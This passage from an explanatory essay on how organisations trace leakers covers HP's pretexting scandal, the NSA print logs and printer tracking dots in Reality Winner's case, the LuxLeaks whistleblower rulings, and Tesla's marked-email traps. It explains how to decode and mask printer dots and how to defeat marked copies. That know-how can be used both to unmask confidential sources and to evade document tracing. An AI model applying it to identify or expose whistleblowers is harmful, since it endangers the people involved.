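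That reason gave HP no right to the telephone records of reporters and relatives, who owed the board no duty of confidentiality. Barton pointed out that he could obtain Dunn's records only by signing a subpoena with the agreement of the committee's senior Democrat. Dunn asked Congress to create a lawful route for companies in HP's position, perhaps an SEC investigation. The proposal was sensible, but no such route existed in 2006, and HP had to work with what its directors would tell it and what its own systems recorded.

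Second, she argued that she had relied on lawyers. She said that she did not design the methods and had repeatedly asked for assurance that they were lawful. Hunsaker wrote in his report to her that they were, Baskins was advising on the search, and Nye's warning never reached her. She was also a target, since the contractors obtained her records too. If all of this is true, it is a strong defence against the charge that she knowingly ordered a crime.

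It is much less convincing as an account of what she knew. Dunn had known since about June 2005 that the investigators were using telephone records, and said she had believed these were publicly available. When Whitfield asked where the public could find them, she did not know. DeLia told Sonsini's firm that he had "no doubt" he had explained the use of impersonation to her. According to the firm's notes of its interview with Dunn, she said someone had probably mentioned false pretences. She disputed both accounts and noted that she was testifying under oath while DeLia was not. She also could not remember taking part in the June 2005 discussion that Baskins wrote down, although she had emailed DeLia the day before to arrange a call with Baskins.

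Dunn was more involved than her description of her role suggests. In an email to DeLia that named the project, she attached the telephone numbers of everyone at a meeting that the press had written about. When Hunsaker sent her the draft of Jacob's message to Kawamoto, she replied that it was "very clever" and that Mark Hurd, by then the chief executive, should approve it too. Hunsaker told his team that she had approved it. Dunn told Congress that her remark embarrassed her and that she had only referred the decision to management. But she did not need a lawyer to see that HP was about to deceive a journalist, and she could have objected.

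Dunn's reliance on HP's lawyers would also have been more reasonable if they had been independent of the search. At Barclays, a separate compliance department told Jes Staley to stay out of the search there, and he had to bypass it to continue. At HP, the ethics lawyer ran the search, so doubts about it went back to him. Sonsini's firm, which had taken no part in the search, needed about two weeks in August 2006 to conclude that it could not vouch for the methods. Dunn could have asked for such a review in June 2005, when she first learned about the telephone records.

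## Reality Winner and the printed intelligence report, 2017

Reality Winner, a 25-year-old contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to a news site. The NSA needed only its own logs to find her, unlike HP, whose contractors lied to telephone companies to get records that HP had no right to see. FBI agents questioned Winner two days after the bureau learned of the leak, and she confessed.

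According to the public court papers, Reality Winner came under suspicion because of print logs and an email about a podcast. Many accounts credit printer tracking dots with catching her, but nothing in the public record shows that the dots identified her.

### From a crease to six names

Winner had served in the Air Force and held a top-secret clearance. In February 2017 she started work for Pluribus International Corporation, a contractor, at a government facility in Georgia. The report she leaked was dated about 5 May. It described hacking by Russian military intelligence before the 2016 US election, including an attack on a company that makes voter-registration software, according to Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017).

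FBI agent Justin Garrick swore two statements about the search for Reality Winner, the first on 3 June in an *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) and the second on 5 June in an *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017). He did not name the agency or the news outlet, but the outlet was The Intercept, an American site founded to publish documents from the NSA leaker Edward Snowden.

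On 30 May The Intercept contacted the agency about an upcoming story and shared a copy of the report. The agency confirmed that the report was genuine and noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. It then checked who had accessed the report and found that six people had printed it. Garrick did not say how many others had only read it on screen. The creases gave the agency a reason to focus on the print log rather than on those readers. Tesla has also used print logs to look for a leaker.

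The inference from the creases was right, but the creases alone didn't prove it, since people also fold pages to fit them into envelopes. Winner later told the FBI that she had folded the report in half and hidden it in her pantyhose, as quoted in Townhall's *Reality Winner Tells FBI How She Smuggled Documents Out of NSA*.

The agency next examined the six people's desk computers and found email contact with The Intercept only on Winner's. It called in the FBI on 1 June.

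Garrick gave the magistrate other reasons to suspect her. On 9 May she had searched the classified system for terms that led her to the report, and she printed it the same day. She printed no other intelligence report that month, and this one had nothing to do with her job. The leaked copy had arrived in an envelope postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where she lived.

Garrick did not say where the other five worked, so it is unclear how much the postmark narrowed the search. It would have come close to singling out Winner if they all worked at NSA headquarters in Maryland, but it would not have helped the agency identify which of the six had sent the report if they all worked in her building.

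### The email about a podcast

Winner's contact with The Intercept consisted of two emails, according to Garrick's warrant application. On 30 March she wrote from a personal Gmail account, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast. The next day the site confirmed that she had subscribed to the service. The agency did not publish the report internally until five weeks later, so the emails cannot have been about leaking it.

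In the arrest affidavit two days later, Garrick left out the podcast and the dates and wrote only that Winner "had e-mail contact with the News Outlet". Early press accounts quoted that version, which would naturally lead readers to assume that she had been arranging the leak from her desk. Fortune (2018) still listed the emails among her blunders without mentioning what they were about.

An innocent email can look very incriminating when there are only six suspects. Suppose that exactly one of the six was the source, and that 2% of innocent employees had written to The Intercept from work, compared with 20% of real sources, because people tend to leak to outlets they already follow. Finding such an email on Winner's computer alone would then raise the chance that she was the source from 17% to about 71%. That would justify investigating her further, but would leave a 29% chance that the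 source was one of the other five. If the outlet were more popular and 10% of innocent employees had written to it, the chance that she was the source would be only 31%.

Starting with the printouts instead of the whole staff's emails also reduced the agency's risk of suspecting the wrong person. If the source was one of the six people who had printed the report, only five innocent people could come under suspicion.

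The searches of 9 May were better evidence than the emails because they concerned the leaked report itself. But a colleague could have taken her printout, and the FBI still needed to connect Winner to the envelope.

### The interview

Garrick and another agent met Winner in her driveway as she came home on the afternoon of 3 June. They had a search warrant and were recording audio. According to The Washington Times (2017), she at first denied sending the report but confessed after the agents said they could prove she had printed it. She admitted searching for the report, printing it, taking it out of the office and mailing it to The Intercept.

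Her lawyers later tried to keep the confession out of court. Winner said that the agents never told her she had the right to remain silent, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. US law requires that warning only when a suspect is in custody, and prosecutors argued that she was not. The *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion to Suppress Defendant's Statements* (2017), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Georgia, pointed out that the agents had told her several times that the conversation was voluntary, that she had suggested the room and that nobody drew a weapon. But ten officers had come to search her house and the agents had taken her phone, so many people in her position would have doubted that they could leave.

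Winner's confession mattered because she admitted mailing the report. The logs could show that she had printed a copy, but not what she did with it afterwards.

### How tracking dots encode a printer and a time

Researchers working with EFF, the digital-rights group, decoded the dots that Xerox's DocuColor printers add to colour pages, and EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the code. The dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats all over the page, so even a fragment may contain a complete grid. The dots are almost invisible in white light but look black under blue light.

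Each column holds one number, which the reader finds by adding up the values of the rows that contain a dot. The seven rows below the top one are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Columns 11 to 14 hold the serial number, with two digits in each. The printer in EFF's example has the serial number 00654321.

| Column | Digits | Rows with a dot | Extra dot in the top row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 00 | None | Yes |
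| 13 | 65 | 64, 1 | Yes |
| 12 | 43 | 32, 8, 2, 1 | Yes |
| 11 | 21 | 16, 4, 1 | No |

The top row is a check for mistakes. The printer adds a dot there when needed to give a column an odd number of dots. The leftmost column does the same for the rows. If someone misreads a single dot, one column and one row will have an even number, and the mistake is where they cross.

Other columns record the date and time in the same way. A page printed at twenty past the hour has dots worth 16 and 4 in its minutes column. Later work, described by ScienceBlogs (2018), found that the printer fills column 10 on a printout but leaves it empty, apart from the check dot, on a photocopy. The same researcher decoded a second pattern used by HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh.

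### Did the dots identify her?

The Intercept published the report on 5 June with the yellow dots still visible. Ted Han, a developer at the document-hosting service DocumentCloud, was among the first to point them out. Robert Graham, a security researcher, then showed on his blog, Errata Security (2017), how to enlarge the image and enter the dots into EFF's decoder. The dots encoded the printer's model number (54), its serial number (29535218) and the printing time (6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017), according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2017).

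Others who decoded the dots got the same date and time but were less sure where the serial number began. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *How a Few Yellow Dots Burned the Intercept's NSA Leaker*, gave the number as either 535218 or 29535218. The date matches the day Garrick said Winner printed the report, so the reading is very probably right.

Graham argued that the NSA logs every print job and could use the dots to find out who had printed the pages. Other writers soon assumed the agency had done so. Fortune wrote that the dots "no doubt clinched the case", while acknowledging that the FBI had not mentioned them in its court filings. According to The Register's *German researchers defeat printers' doc-tracking dots* (2018), the technique "helped to sink" Winner. The Los Angeles Times (2017) was more careful, reporting only that Graham's analysis suggested the agency's task might have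 been even easier than the FBI described.

The common account that printer dots exposed Winner is unproven. The dots in the published version cannot have led anyone to her, because the FBI arrested her on 3 June, before publication. Only the dots in the copy that The Intercept gave the NSA on 30 May could have done so. Garrick did not mention dots in the arrest affidavit or in the longer warrant application, and the method he described did not need them, because the NSA had a log showing that six people had printed the report.

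Someone may still have looked at the dots, even though Garrick did not mention them. He stated in both documents that he was not including everything he knew. At a hearing on 8 June, a prosecutor told the judge that the government faced "very strict limitations" on what it could say, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Transcript of Arraignment and Detention Hearing* (2017). The list of filings in Stand With Reality's *Original Court Documents*, compiled by Winner's supporters, includes dozens of classified or restricted entries.

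Six people had printed the report, and the dots could have shown whose copy reached The Intercept if the log recorded the printer and the minute of each job. That would have been much stronger evidence than a request for podcast transcripts. An agent who had this evidence and was free to use it would probably have included it in a warrant application, so Garrick's omission is mild evidence that the FBI did not rely on the dots.

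### Masking the dots

The publicity prompted interest in ways to defeat the dots. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found several patterns that nobody had described before, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). The university's announcement repeated reports that the dots had identified Winner. Richter, Escher and colleagues presented the findings in *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018) at a computer security workshop, and released a program that can read and mask the dots.

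The program masks a printer's code by printing extra yellow dots in the empty positions of the grid, since a user can't easily stop the printer from adding its own pattern. Someone who later reads the grid can no longer tell which dots carry the serial number and time.

Graham suggested printing or scanning in black and white as a simpler precaution. Every pixel in the scan needs to be either black or white, because a greyscale image can preserve the yellow dots as faint grey ones.

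None of this would have taken Winner off the agency's list of six people who had printed the report. Masking hides which printer produced a page and when, but the print server still records that an employee sent the file to a printer. Winner was also the only one of the six whose computer showed an email to The Intercept.

### What The Intercept gave away

The Intercept did not know who its source was, but it passed on several facts about the document while trying to authenticate it.

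| Date in 2017 | What The Intercept shared | Who received it | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Photographs of the report, and its postmark | A government contractor | Which report had leaked, and where the sender posted it |
| 30 May | A copy of the report | The agency | That the source had a paper copy |
| 5 June | The report, with visible dots | The public | When and on which printer someone had printed it |

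The contractor knew the reporter, who consulted him as a friendly expert and sent him the photographs by text message. He thought the report was a fake, but on 1 June he told the agency about the exchange. When asked which report it was, he read the number off the pictures on his phone. The agency also learned of the postmark through him.

*The Intercept promised to reveal everything. Then its own scandal hit*, a *New York Times* column by Ben Smith reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes internal emails and two unpublished reviews of the affair that Smith obtained. The reporter, Matthew Cole, said during the first review that it had occurred to him that the agency would run an audit if the source had used a government printer. He then forgot about it. He did not consult two leading digital security experts who worked a few steps from his desk in New York, and later called this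 a "face plant".

Betsy Reed, the editor-in-chief, took responsibility in July 2017, writing in The Intercept (2017) that its practices had fallen short at several points and that it should have taken greater precautions. The site's parent company, First Look Media, helped pay for Winner's defence. According to the column in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a company lawyer finished the second review four months after Reed's statement. He criticized the decision to share the document with the agency, the conversation about the postmark and the publication of the dots.

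Accounts of the first review conflict. Smith reported that Reed had assigned it to the head of research, who worked for her, and that staff asked why no outside law firm had been involved. The Intercept (2020) replied that an outside lawyer had conducted the first review and that both lawyers answered to the company's general counsel. Nobody lost their job over the errors. Laura Poitras, one of the site's founders, said in an open letter (Poitras) that the company had fired her after she criticized its source protection and its handling of the review.

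In the same 2020 reply, The Intercept called the suggestion that its errors had led to her capture "untrue". It quoted a 2017 *Washington Post* article, according to which Winner's own mistakes would probably have got her caught whatever the reporter did. This argument has merit, because the agency would have identified the leaked document from any accurate story about it and then checked its logs. Winner had looked for the report without a work reason, and it was the only thing she printed that month.

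But the denial goes too far. By Garrick's account, the search began with the copy that The Intercept handed over, and the creases on it led investigators to the print log. If the site had described the report's contents without showing the pages, the agency would have had to consider everyone who had opened the file, including anyone who might have photographed a screen or copied the text by hand. It might still have identified Winner, but probably not in four days. The Intercept could not responsibly publish an unsigned document without checking it, but it could have asked the same questions and revealed less by retyping the passages it wanted to check and not disclosing the postmark.

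### Terry Albury and the requests for named documents

The Intercept may also have helped to expose an earlier source, an FBI agent in Minneapolis called Terry Albury, by asking for government records. Its Freedom of Information Act requests, filed in March 2016, referred to secret FBI documents. A requester who can identify a secret document has probably seen it or spoken to somebody who has. According to the *Star Tribune*'s account of the warrant applications, quoted by TheBlaze (2018), the FBI compared the references with its computer records and found that Albury had opened the documents. One, dated August 2011, had a grey highlight that was not on the original. The highlight ran across a line of text, and the records showed that Albury had cut and pasted within that document and printed the result a month before the requests.

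A list of documents narrows the pool of suspects much faster than a single document. If 300 people have opened the first document and 300 the second, perhaps only 40 have opened both, and each further title rules out more people. The method is less precise when a whole team reads the same files for its work. OpenAI has reportedly automated a similar comparison between news articles and its own access records. In Albury's case, the highlight was the more distinctive clue, because he had apparently created his own marked copy by editing the document.

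Prosecutors charged him in March 2018 with two counts under the Espionage Act, the law they had used against Winner. His lawyers said he did not dispute the accusations, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. He pleaded guilty and received a four-year sentence that October.

### Whistleblower or leaker?

Winner told the FBI that she believed the public should have the information. Her supporters argue that events proved her right. According to The Intercept (2018), its story did much to warn local election officials, who had not known about the threat. The Intercept had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument has other support. Local officials run American elections, so a warning that foreign hackers have attacked their suppliers is more useful to them than to most readers.

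The government's case was about who may decide to release such a warning. In its indictment, *United States of America v. Reality Leigh Winner* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia, 2017), the grand jury charged that Winner had no need to know the report's contents and that the news outlet was not entitled to receive them. She had accepted a duty to protect secrets when she took her clearance, and by Garrick's account she acknowledged that the report could be used to harm the United States. Intelligence staff can lawfully take complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but she went to neither.

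Those channels would not have suited her purpose very well. They exist for reports of wrongdoing inside the government, but this document described wrongdoing by Russia, and her superiors already knew about it because the agency had written the document. She would count as a whistleblower in the ordinary sense only if the wrong was the government's failure to warn the people who ran the elections. That is an arguable position, but it is an objection to a decision about secrecy, and the law gives a contractor no right to overrule such decisions by leaking a document.

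Legally, Winner was a leaker and her disclosure was not protected. Prosecutors charged her under a section of the Espionage Act that covers anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to it, with reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The section has no exception for disclosures that serve the public. The Intercept objected that Congress wrote the law for spies and traitors, and that courts should judge disclosures to the press under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

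Winner changed her plea to guilty in June 2018, so no jury heard either argument. On 23 August a judge sentenced her to 63 months in prison, a little over half the ten-year maximum. She caught the coronavirus in a federal prison in Texas in 2020. She left prison early for good behaviour in June 2021, four years after her arrest.

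## PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Luxembourg tax documents, 2010–2023

European human rights law can protect a leak that serves the public, unlike the US law used against Reality Winner. In 2012 Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Luxembourg, gave a French journalist the tax returns of well-known companies. PwC identified him, searched his home under a court order and dismissed him, and Luxembourg's courts convicted him. In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

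A colleague, Antoine Deltour, had given the same journalist a much larger set of documents in 2011. PwC identified him too, but the Luxembourg courts accepted him as a whistleblower. *Halet v. Luxembourg* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) gives the fullest account of both cases and summarizes the Luxembourg judgments.

### Telling two sources apart

PwC prepared tax returns for multinational companies and requested advance rulings for them from the Luxembourg authorities. An advance ruling tells a company how the authorities will tax a planned arrangement. Some of these rulings let companies move income between subsidiaries and pay far less than the legal tax rate.

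Deltour, an auditor, copied 45,000 pages on 13 October 2010, the day before he left the firm. They included 538 files of advance rulings. He gave them to the journalist Édouard Perrin, who used them on the French television programme *Cash Investigation* on 11 May 2012. The programme did not name its source, but it showed the documents on screen, and viewers could identify 24 PwC clients.

PwC's first internal investigation established when the copying took place and how many pages were copied. Such exact details suggest that PwC's systems had logged the copying, though the judgment does not describe the records used. Copying 45,000 pages just before leaving the firm stands out far more than opening a few files for work.

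Halet saw the programme and wrote to Perrin ten days later from his private email address, offering more documents. They met in Metz, in eastern France, that October. Perrin then asked him to open a new email account. Halet attached documents to unsent drafts and gave Perrin the password through another channel, so that Perrin could log in and collect them. By mid-December he had passed on fourteen tax returns and two letters.

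This method avoids sending messages between the two people, but it can't hide the upload from an employer whose network carries it. Luxembourg's Court of Appeal found that the data left PwC's server when Halet attached it to the drafts, which suggests he was on PwC's network. It is unclear whether PwC noticed.

A second programme, on 10 June 2013, showed one ruling that PwC knew Deltour had taken and four tax returns issued after he left in October 2010. PwC now knew that a second source had been able to get its documents after he had gone.

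In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published 554 files online as LuxLeaks. PwC set aside the 538 files of rulings it had traced to Deltour, which left sixteen documents. PwC therefore had a complete list of what the second source had given Perrin.

A second internal investigation led to Halet, but the judgment does not explain how. The Court of Appeal noted that he was one of a limited number of people with access to a directory called "Tax Process", which held some of the returns. His job was to collect returns, scan them and save them to a secure directory. PwC could have compared the access logs for all sixteen documents, much as the FBI did with the documents that exposed Terry Albury. The fourteen returns came from different companies, which would also point to someone who handled paperwork for many clients. But Halet did this work with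 a team, so access alone might not have identified him.

### The search and the settlement

PwC obtained a court order that let it search Halet's home in November 2014 and recover his correspondence with Perrin, according to Delano's *Luxleaks journalists appeal rejected*. A bailiff seized his computer equipment. The order probably came from a French court, because Halet lived in France and a tribunal in Metz later heard a challenge to it.

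PwC took the proper route of asking a judge for private records, whereas Hewlett-Packard's contractors had lied to get them. This route also offered better evidence than an access log, because messages to a journalist can show that someone passed on a document.

But the messages were also a journalist's correspondence with his source. Perrin challenged the order, and the presiding judge in Metz, Pierre Wagner, rejected the challenge after January 2018. Wagner held that Perrin had waited too long and that the protection of sources did not entitle him to question the order. He also noted that Luxembourg's highest court had by then refused to recognize Halet as a whistleblower. That was a poor reason to uphold a 2014 search, which took place before any court had considered Halet's status, and the 2023 ruling undermined it. Wagner's other two reasons did not depend on Halet's status. He ordered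 Perrin to pay PwC €3,000.

On 2 December 2014, within about a month of the search, Halet signed a settlement with PwC. The firm limited its claim for damages to one symbolic euro. In return, Halet let the firm register a €10 million mortgage on his assets and accepted that he would lose his job when his sick leave ended. Delano reports that he also promised to stay silent or pay PwC €10 million. The mortgage presumably secured that promise, although neither the promise nor the search appears in the judgment.

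Halet was prosecuted despite the settlement. Three weeks after he signed it, PwC filed a further criminal complaint about the sixteen documents, and on 29 December it dismissed him.

### Why Luxembourg protected only Deltour

Luxembourg tried Deltour, Halet and Perrin together. In June 2016 the District Court acquitted Perrin but convicted Deltour and Halet of theft from their employer, fraudulent computer access, breaches of secrecy and laundering.

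| Court and date | Deltour | Halet |
|---|---|---|
| District Court, June 2016 | 12 months suspended, €1,500 fine | 9 months suspended, €1,000 fine |
| Court of Appeal, March 2017 | 6 months suspended, €1,500 fine | €1,000 fine |
| Court of Cassation, January 2018 | Judgment quashed | Appeal dismissed |
| Court of Appeal, May 2018 | Acquitted over the tax documents | – |

The Court of Appeal found that Luxembourg's whistleblower laws did not cover the case, so it applied Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. In 2017 it excused Deltour for giving the documents to Perrin but not for copying them, because he had not yet planned to publish them when he made the copies. The Court of Cassation rejected this distinction, reasoning that protecting the disclosure would be useless if a whistleblower could still be punished for taking the documents.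 Deltour remained guilty only of taking some internal training documents on the same day, and the court imposed no sentence for that.

Halet's case failed on a different point. The Court of Appeal found that the returns he disclosed gave the public no "essential, new and previously unknown" information, since Deltour's documents had already started the debate, and that the harm to PwC outweighed the small public benefit. It also held against Halet that he had chosen the returns because the companies were famous. The court accepted that he had acted in good faith, that the documents were genuine and that going to the media was the only realistic way to raise the alarm. Even the prosecution conceded his good faith and asked only for a fine.

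The main difference between Deltour and Halet was that Deltour leaked his documents first. Deltour won protection even though he had taken 45,000 pages before deciding to publish any, while Halet, who took sixteen documents in order to disclose them, was denied it.

### The six-part test

Halet then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The case was against Luxembourg, not PwC, because the Court decides whether states have violated the Convention. The Court used six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova*, its 2008 judgment about a public official who had disclosed confidential information. It examines each criterion separately, in no fixed order, and then judges them together.

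| Criterion | What the Court asks | Result for Halet |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Should the person have reported internally or to an authority first? | Met: going to the media was acceptable |
| Authenticity | Did the person check the information as far as possible? | Met: the documents were genuine |
| Good faith | Did the person act for gain, from a grudge or with another hidden motive? | Met: he wanted to inform the public |
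| Public interest | How valuable was the information to the public? | Strong enough to outweigh the harm |
| Harm | What damage did the disclosure cause, and to whom? | Real, but outweighed |
| Sanction | How severe was the punishment, and might it deter others? | Disproportionate |

An employee should normally report internally first, but the Court allows exceptions when the internal channel is ineffective, the employee risks retaliation, or the information concerns the employer's core business. Halet's case fell under the last exception. Arranging low taxes was legal in Luxembourg and part of PwC's normal work, so he had no wrongdoing to report to his managers.

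Under the second criterion, someone who checks information carefully can keep protection even if it turns out to be wrong, but someone who merely passes on a rumour can't. Under the third, the Court considers motive, unlike the European Union's whistleblower directive, but it found no reason to doubt Halet's.

For the fourth criterion, the Court gave the most weight to reports of illegal acts, less to reports of acts that are legal but reprehensible, and the least to information that sparks a debate about whether something harms the public.

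The fifth criterion originally covered only harm to the employer. In Halet's case, the Court widened it to include harm to clients and to public interests such as professional secrecy, the legal duty of accountants and their staff not to reveal clients' affairs.

### Why the Grand Chamber reversed the first ruling

In May 2021 a panel of seven judges rejected Halet's complaint by five votes to two. The majority thought Luxembourg's courts had struck a fair balance and that a €1,000 fine was too mild to discourage other employees from speaking out. Halet asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen judges, which ruled for him by twelve votes to five on 14 February 2023.

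The Grand Chamber held that the Court of Appeal had taken too narrow a view of the public interest. It reasoned that a debate does not end with the first disclosure, and that someone may have to raise the alarm several times before the authorities act. The judges also thought that Halet's choice of famous companies helped the public to follow the debate, and that any taxpayer could understand a tax return, whereas few people could understand the corporate structures behind an advance ruling. Halet had argued that the papers attached to one group's returns recorded annual general meetings lasting an average of one minute, which suggested that the group did no real business in Luxembourg.

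The Grand Chamber also held that the Court of Appeal had assessed the harm badly, because it had counted only the damage to PwC and had not explained how large that damage was or why it outweighed the public interest. The Grand Chamber accepted that PwC's reputation had suffered but found no sign of lasting damage. Press reports described a difficult year for the firm, followed by higher revenue and a larger workforce.

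The Grand Chamber then weighed the interests itself. In addition to PwC's losses, it counted the harm to PwC's clients, the public interest in preventing theft and the breach of professional secrecy against Halet, but still found that the public interest in the disclosure was greater. This is the least satisfying part of the judgment, because the Grand Chamber had criticized the Court of Appeal for leaving out several kinds of harm but did not say how much weight each one deserved or how close the result was.

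Finally, the Grand Chamber disagreed that Halet's small fine was harmless. It reasoned that the conviction mattered more than the amount, and that the conviction and his dismissal together might discourage other employees from disclosing information that the public needed.

### The dissenting judges

Four of the five dissenting judges wrote a joint opinion. They mainly objected to the Court's third category of public-interest information, which covers information that merely sparks a debate. They argued that almost anything could qualify, including a leader's health or a politician's bank balance, which doctors and banks keep secret for good reason. They also thought the new category was unnecessary, because the practices Halet exposed could count as legal but reprehensible. The fifth dissenter, Jon Fridrik Kjølbro, also objected to the category.

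The majority partly answered this by giving information of the third kind the least weight and requiring judges to take into account any duty of secrecy that the person broke. That may guide a judge reviewing a disclosure, but it gives little help to an employee deciding whether to make one. Halet could hardly have predicted the result, given that Luxembourg's courts and the two Strasbourg panels disagreed about the same sixteen documents. A narrower rule would not have removed the problem, though, because even the dissenters admitted that it is hard to say which legal acts are reprehensible.

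They also argued that the Court had changed its test and then faulted Luxembourg for failing to meet the new version. This is a fair complaint about the harms the Court of Appeal left out, since only harm to the employer counted under the older test. It is less convincing about the public interest, because the Court had earlier held that new information can contribute to an existing debate.

Their view of the settlement is harder to accept. They compared Halet's dismissal to a divorce by mutual consent and took the €10 million mortgage as a sign that both sides then believed the damage was very large. But Halet had signed soon after a bailiff took his computers, so his signature may show only that PwC was in a much stronger position.

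### Protection after identification

Halet won more than eight years after he signed the settlement. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, describe a legal battle of more than ten years, which is right only if counted from his disclosure in 2012. By the time he won, he had lost his job and been convicted of a crime.

The Court ordered Luxembourg to pay him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 towards his legal costs. He had claimed €77,309 in costs, so if he had to pay all of that himself, the two awards together fell €22,309 short.

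ICIJ's *European court reverses course to rule in favor of LuxLeaks whistleblower* presents the ruling as recognition that Halet was a whistleblower rather than a criminal. That is a reasonable summary of the result, although the Court declined to define "whistleblower". The practical effect was narrower, since the Court made no order about his job, the settlement or the mortgage, and PwC was not a party to the case.

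None of the six criteria concerns how an employer identified a source, so the judgment neither approved nor condemned PwC's search of Halet's home. Its assessment of the sanctions covered the dismissal and the €1,000 fine, but not the €10 million mortgage. The judgment gives employers no guidance on whether they may search for a source, though it shows that a court might later overturn the source's conviction.

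The law can also conflict with an employee's need for anonymity. The European Court of Human Rights says that an employee may need protection when they are the only person, or one of a few, who knows what is happening at work, because they are best placed to warn others. But Halet's access to the "Tax Process" directory, where he found the returns, also made him one of a small number of possible sources.

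The ruling may help later whistleblowers more than it helped Halet. National courts can now apply the wider test at a first trial, and prosecutors who expect to lose may decide not to bring charges. But an employee the firm has identified may lose their job before a prosecutor looks at the case.

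## Tesla's marked emails and leak investigations, 2008–2020

An access log is little help in finding a leaker when a company has emailed the same message to everyone. The company can instead send marked copies, which differ slightly from one recipient to the next, so that a leaked copy can be traced. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has said that the company caught a leaker this way around 2008. That claim rests on his word, and other accounts say the leaker was identified through a printer log or fingerprints.

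Tesla's search for another source in 2018 is much better documented. It led to Martin Tripp, a factory technician who had given a reporter figures on waste, and ended with Tripp agreeing to pay Tesla $400,000.

### A code in the spaces

Musk described the method on Twitter in October 2022, in posts that NDTV reproduced. Tesla sent everyone what looked like the same email, but each copy had its own pattern of one or two spaces between sentences, which formed a "binary signature". When someone asked what happened to the people Tesla caught, he replied that they "were invited to further their career elsewhere".

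Each gap between sentences can be one space or two, so *n* gaps can distinguish 2ⁿ people, and eight gaps are enough for 256. In a simple version, the company numbers its staff, writes each number in binary, and uses one space for a 0 and two for a 1. Employee 77 is 01001101 in binary, so her copy has a double space at the second, fifth, sixth and eighth gaps. Anyone at the company who finds the leaked copy can work out the number from the gaps and look up the employee.

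A nine-sentence email has eight gaps between sentences, which allow 256 versions. Tesla reportedly had fewer than 400 employees in October 2008, and if it had more than 256, it would have needed a tenth sentence to send each one a different version. The Intercept (2022) calculated that nine sentences allow 512 versions because it also counted a space after the last sentence.

Even an excerpt of the email can narrow the search. Each visible gap between sentences halves the number of possible leakers, so a newspaper that quotes three consecutive sentences with their original spacing reveals two gaps and cuts 256 people to 64.

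A code that uses every possible pattern can also identify the wrong person. If employee 77 accidentally deletes the extra space in the last gap, her copy will match employee 76's. The company could prevent this by using one more gap to give every copy an even number of double spaces. A single slip would then produce an odd number, which would match nobody's copy. The check dots on a Xerox printout work on the same principle. Musk did not say whether Tesla's code had any such check.

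### How to defeat a marked copy

Retyping the email with ordinary spacing erases the code, along with any marks hidden in fonts or lookalike characters. Publishing the email online may also hide the code, because web browsers normally show two spaces in a row as one, although the extra space can remain in the page's HTML.

In 2009, according to a Gawker report quoted by The Intercept, Musk sent each Tesla employee a slightly different version of an email, with "I am" in some copies and "I'm" in others. Carefully retyping such an email reproduces the mark. Paraphrasing removes it, as long as the writer quotes nothing. But even a paraphrase will identify the source if the company told each suspect a different fact, such as a product feature it mentioned to nobody else.

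Two employees who compare their copies will see that the company marked the email, but they will miss any gap where their copies agree. With eight gaps and randomly assigned codes, two copies differ at about four gaps on average. If the pair make those four match and leak the result, the other four still narrow 256 people to 16, including both of them. Rewriting the whole message is safer if they find any difference.

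Gawker also reported that the 2009 trap failed because Tesla's general counsel apparently forwarded his own copy to everyone in the company. Staff could then compare it with theirs or leak his version instead. Gawker's report seems to be the only source for this story, but it is plausible. Anyone who doesn't know about the marks may forward the message, and telling more people about them makes the leaker more likely to find out.

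### Who wrote the 2008 letter?

The leak behind Musk's story appears to be a letter that Valleywag, a Silicon Valley blog, published in 2008. Gawker's *Tesla Motors has $9 million in the bank, may not deliver cars* reproduces it. The writer claimed to have worked at Tesla for four years and to have learned at a staff meeting the previous evening that the company had only about $9 million in the bank. Musk confirmed the figure. Tesla had taken deposits on more than 1,200 cars and delivered fewer than 50, and the writer accused it of deceiving its customers. That accusation makes the letter look more like whistleblowing than an ordinary leak, but there is no sign that a court or regulator considered whether the law protected the writer.

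Four days later a Tesla employee apologized for writing the letter. Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives the most detailed account of the search. In The Intercept's retelling, Musk retyped the letter in a Word document, printed it and searched the printer logs for a job of the same size. According to *Elon Musk's Long Obsession With Sabotage* (2018), Musk instead pasted in the text and checked the file size, and a match in the logs led him to the person who had printed the letter. Both versions come from Vance's book, so they do not confirm each other.

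The method works because texts of similar length, saved in the same program, make files of roughly similar size. A size match is weaker evidence than the log that exposed Reality Winner, which showed who had printed a particular report. If Tesla's printers handled 500 jobs that week and 2% were about the right size, Musk would have had ten matches. The timing would have narrowed these down, because the writer must have finished the letter after the staff meeting and before it was published. It is unclear why anyone would print a letter meant for a blog.

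According to The Intercept, The Sunday Times and Gawker reported that investigators took fingerprints from a printout near a copier. Neither report explained whose fingerprints Tesla had for comparison. This account and Vance's could both be true, since finding a printout would have given Musk a reason to check the printer logs.

The spacing story fits the letter least well. The employee wrote the letter, so it could not have contained a code added by Tesla. A marked email could have exposed the letter's author only if Tesla sent one after the letter appeared and the same person leaked it, all within four days. It seems more likely that Musk, fourteen years later, was thinking of another leaker or had confused the letter with the email trap that Gawker reported in 2009.

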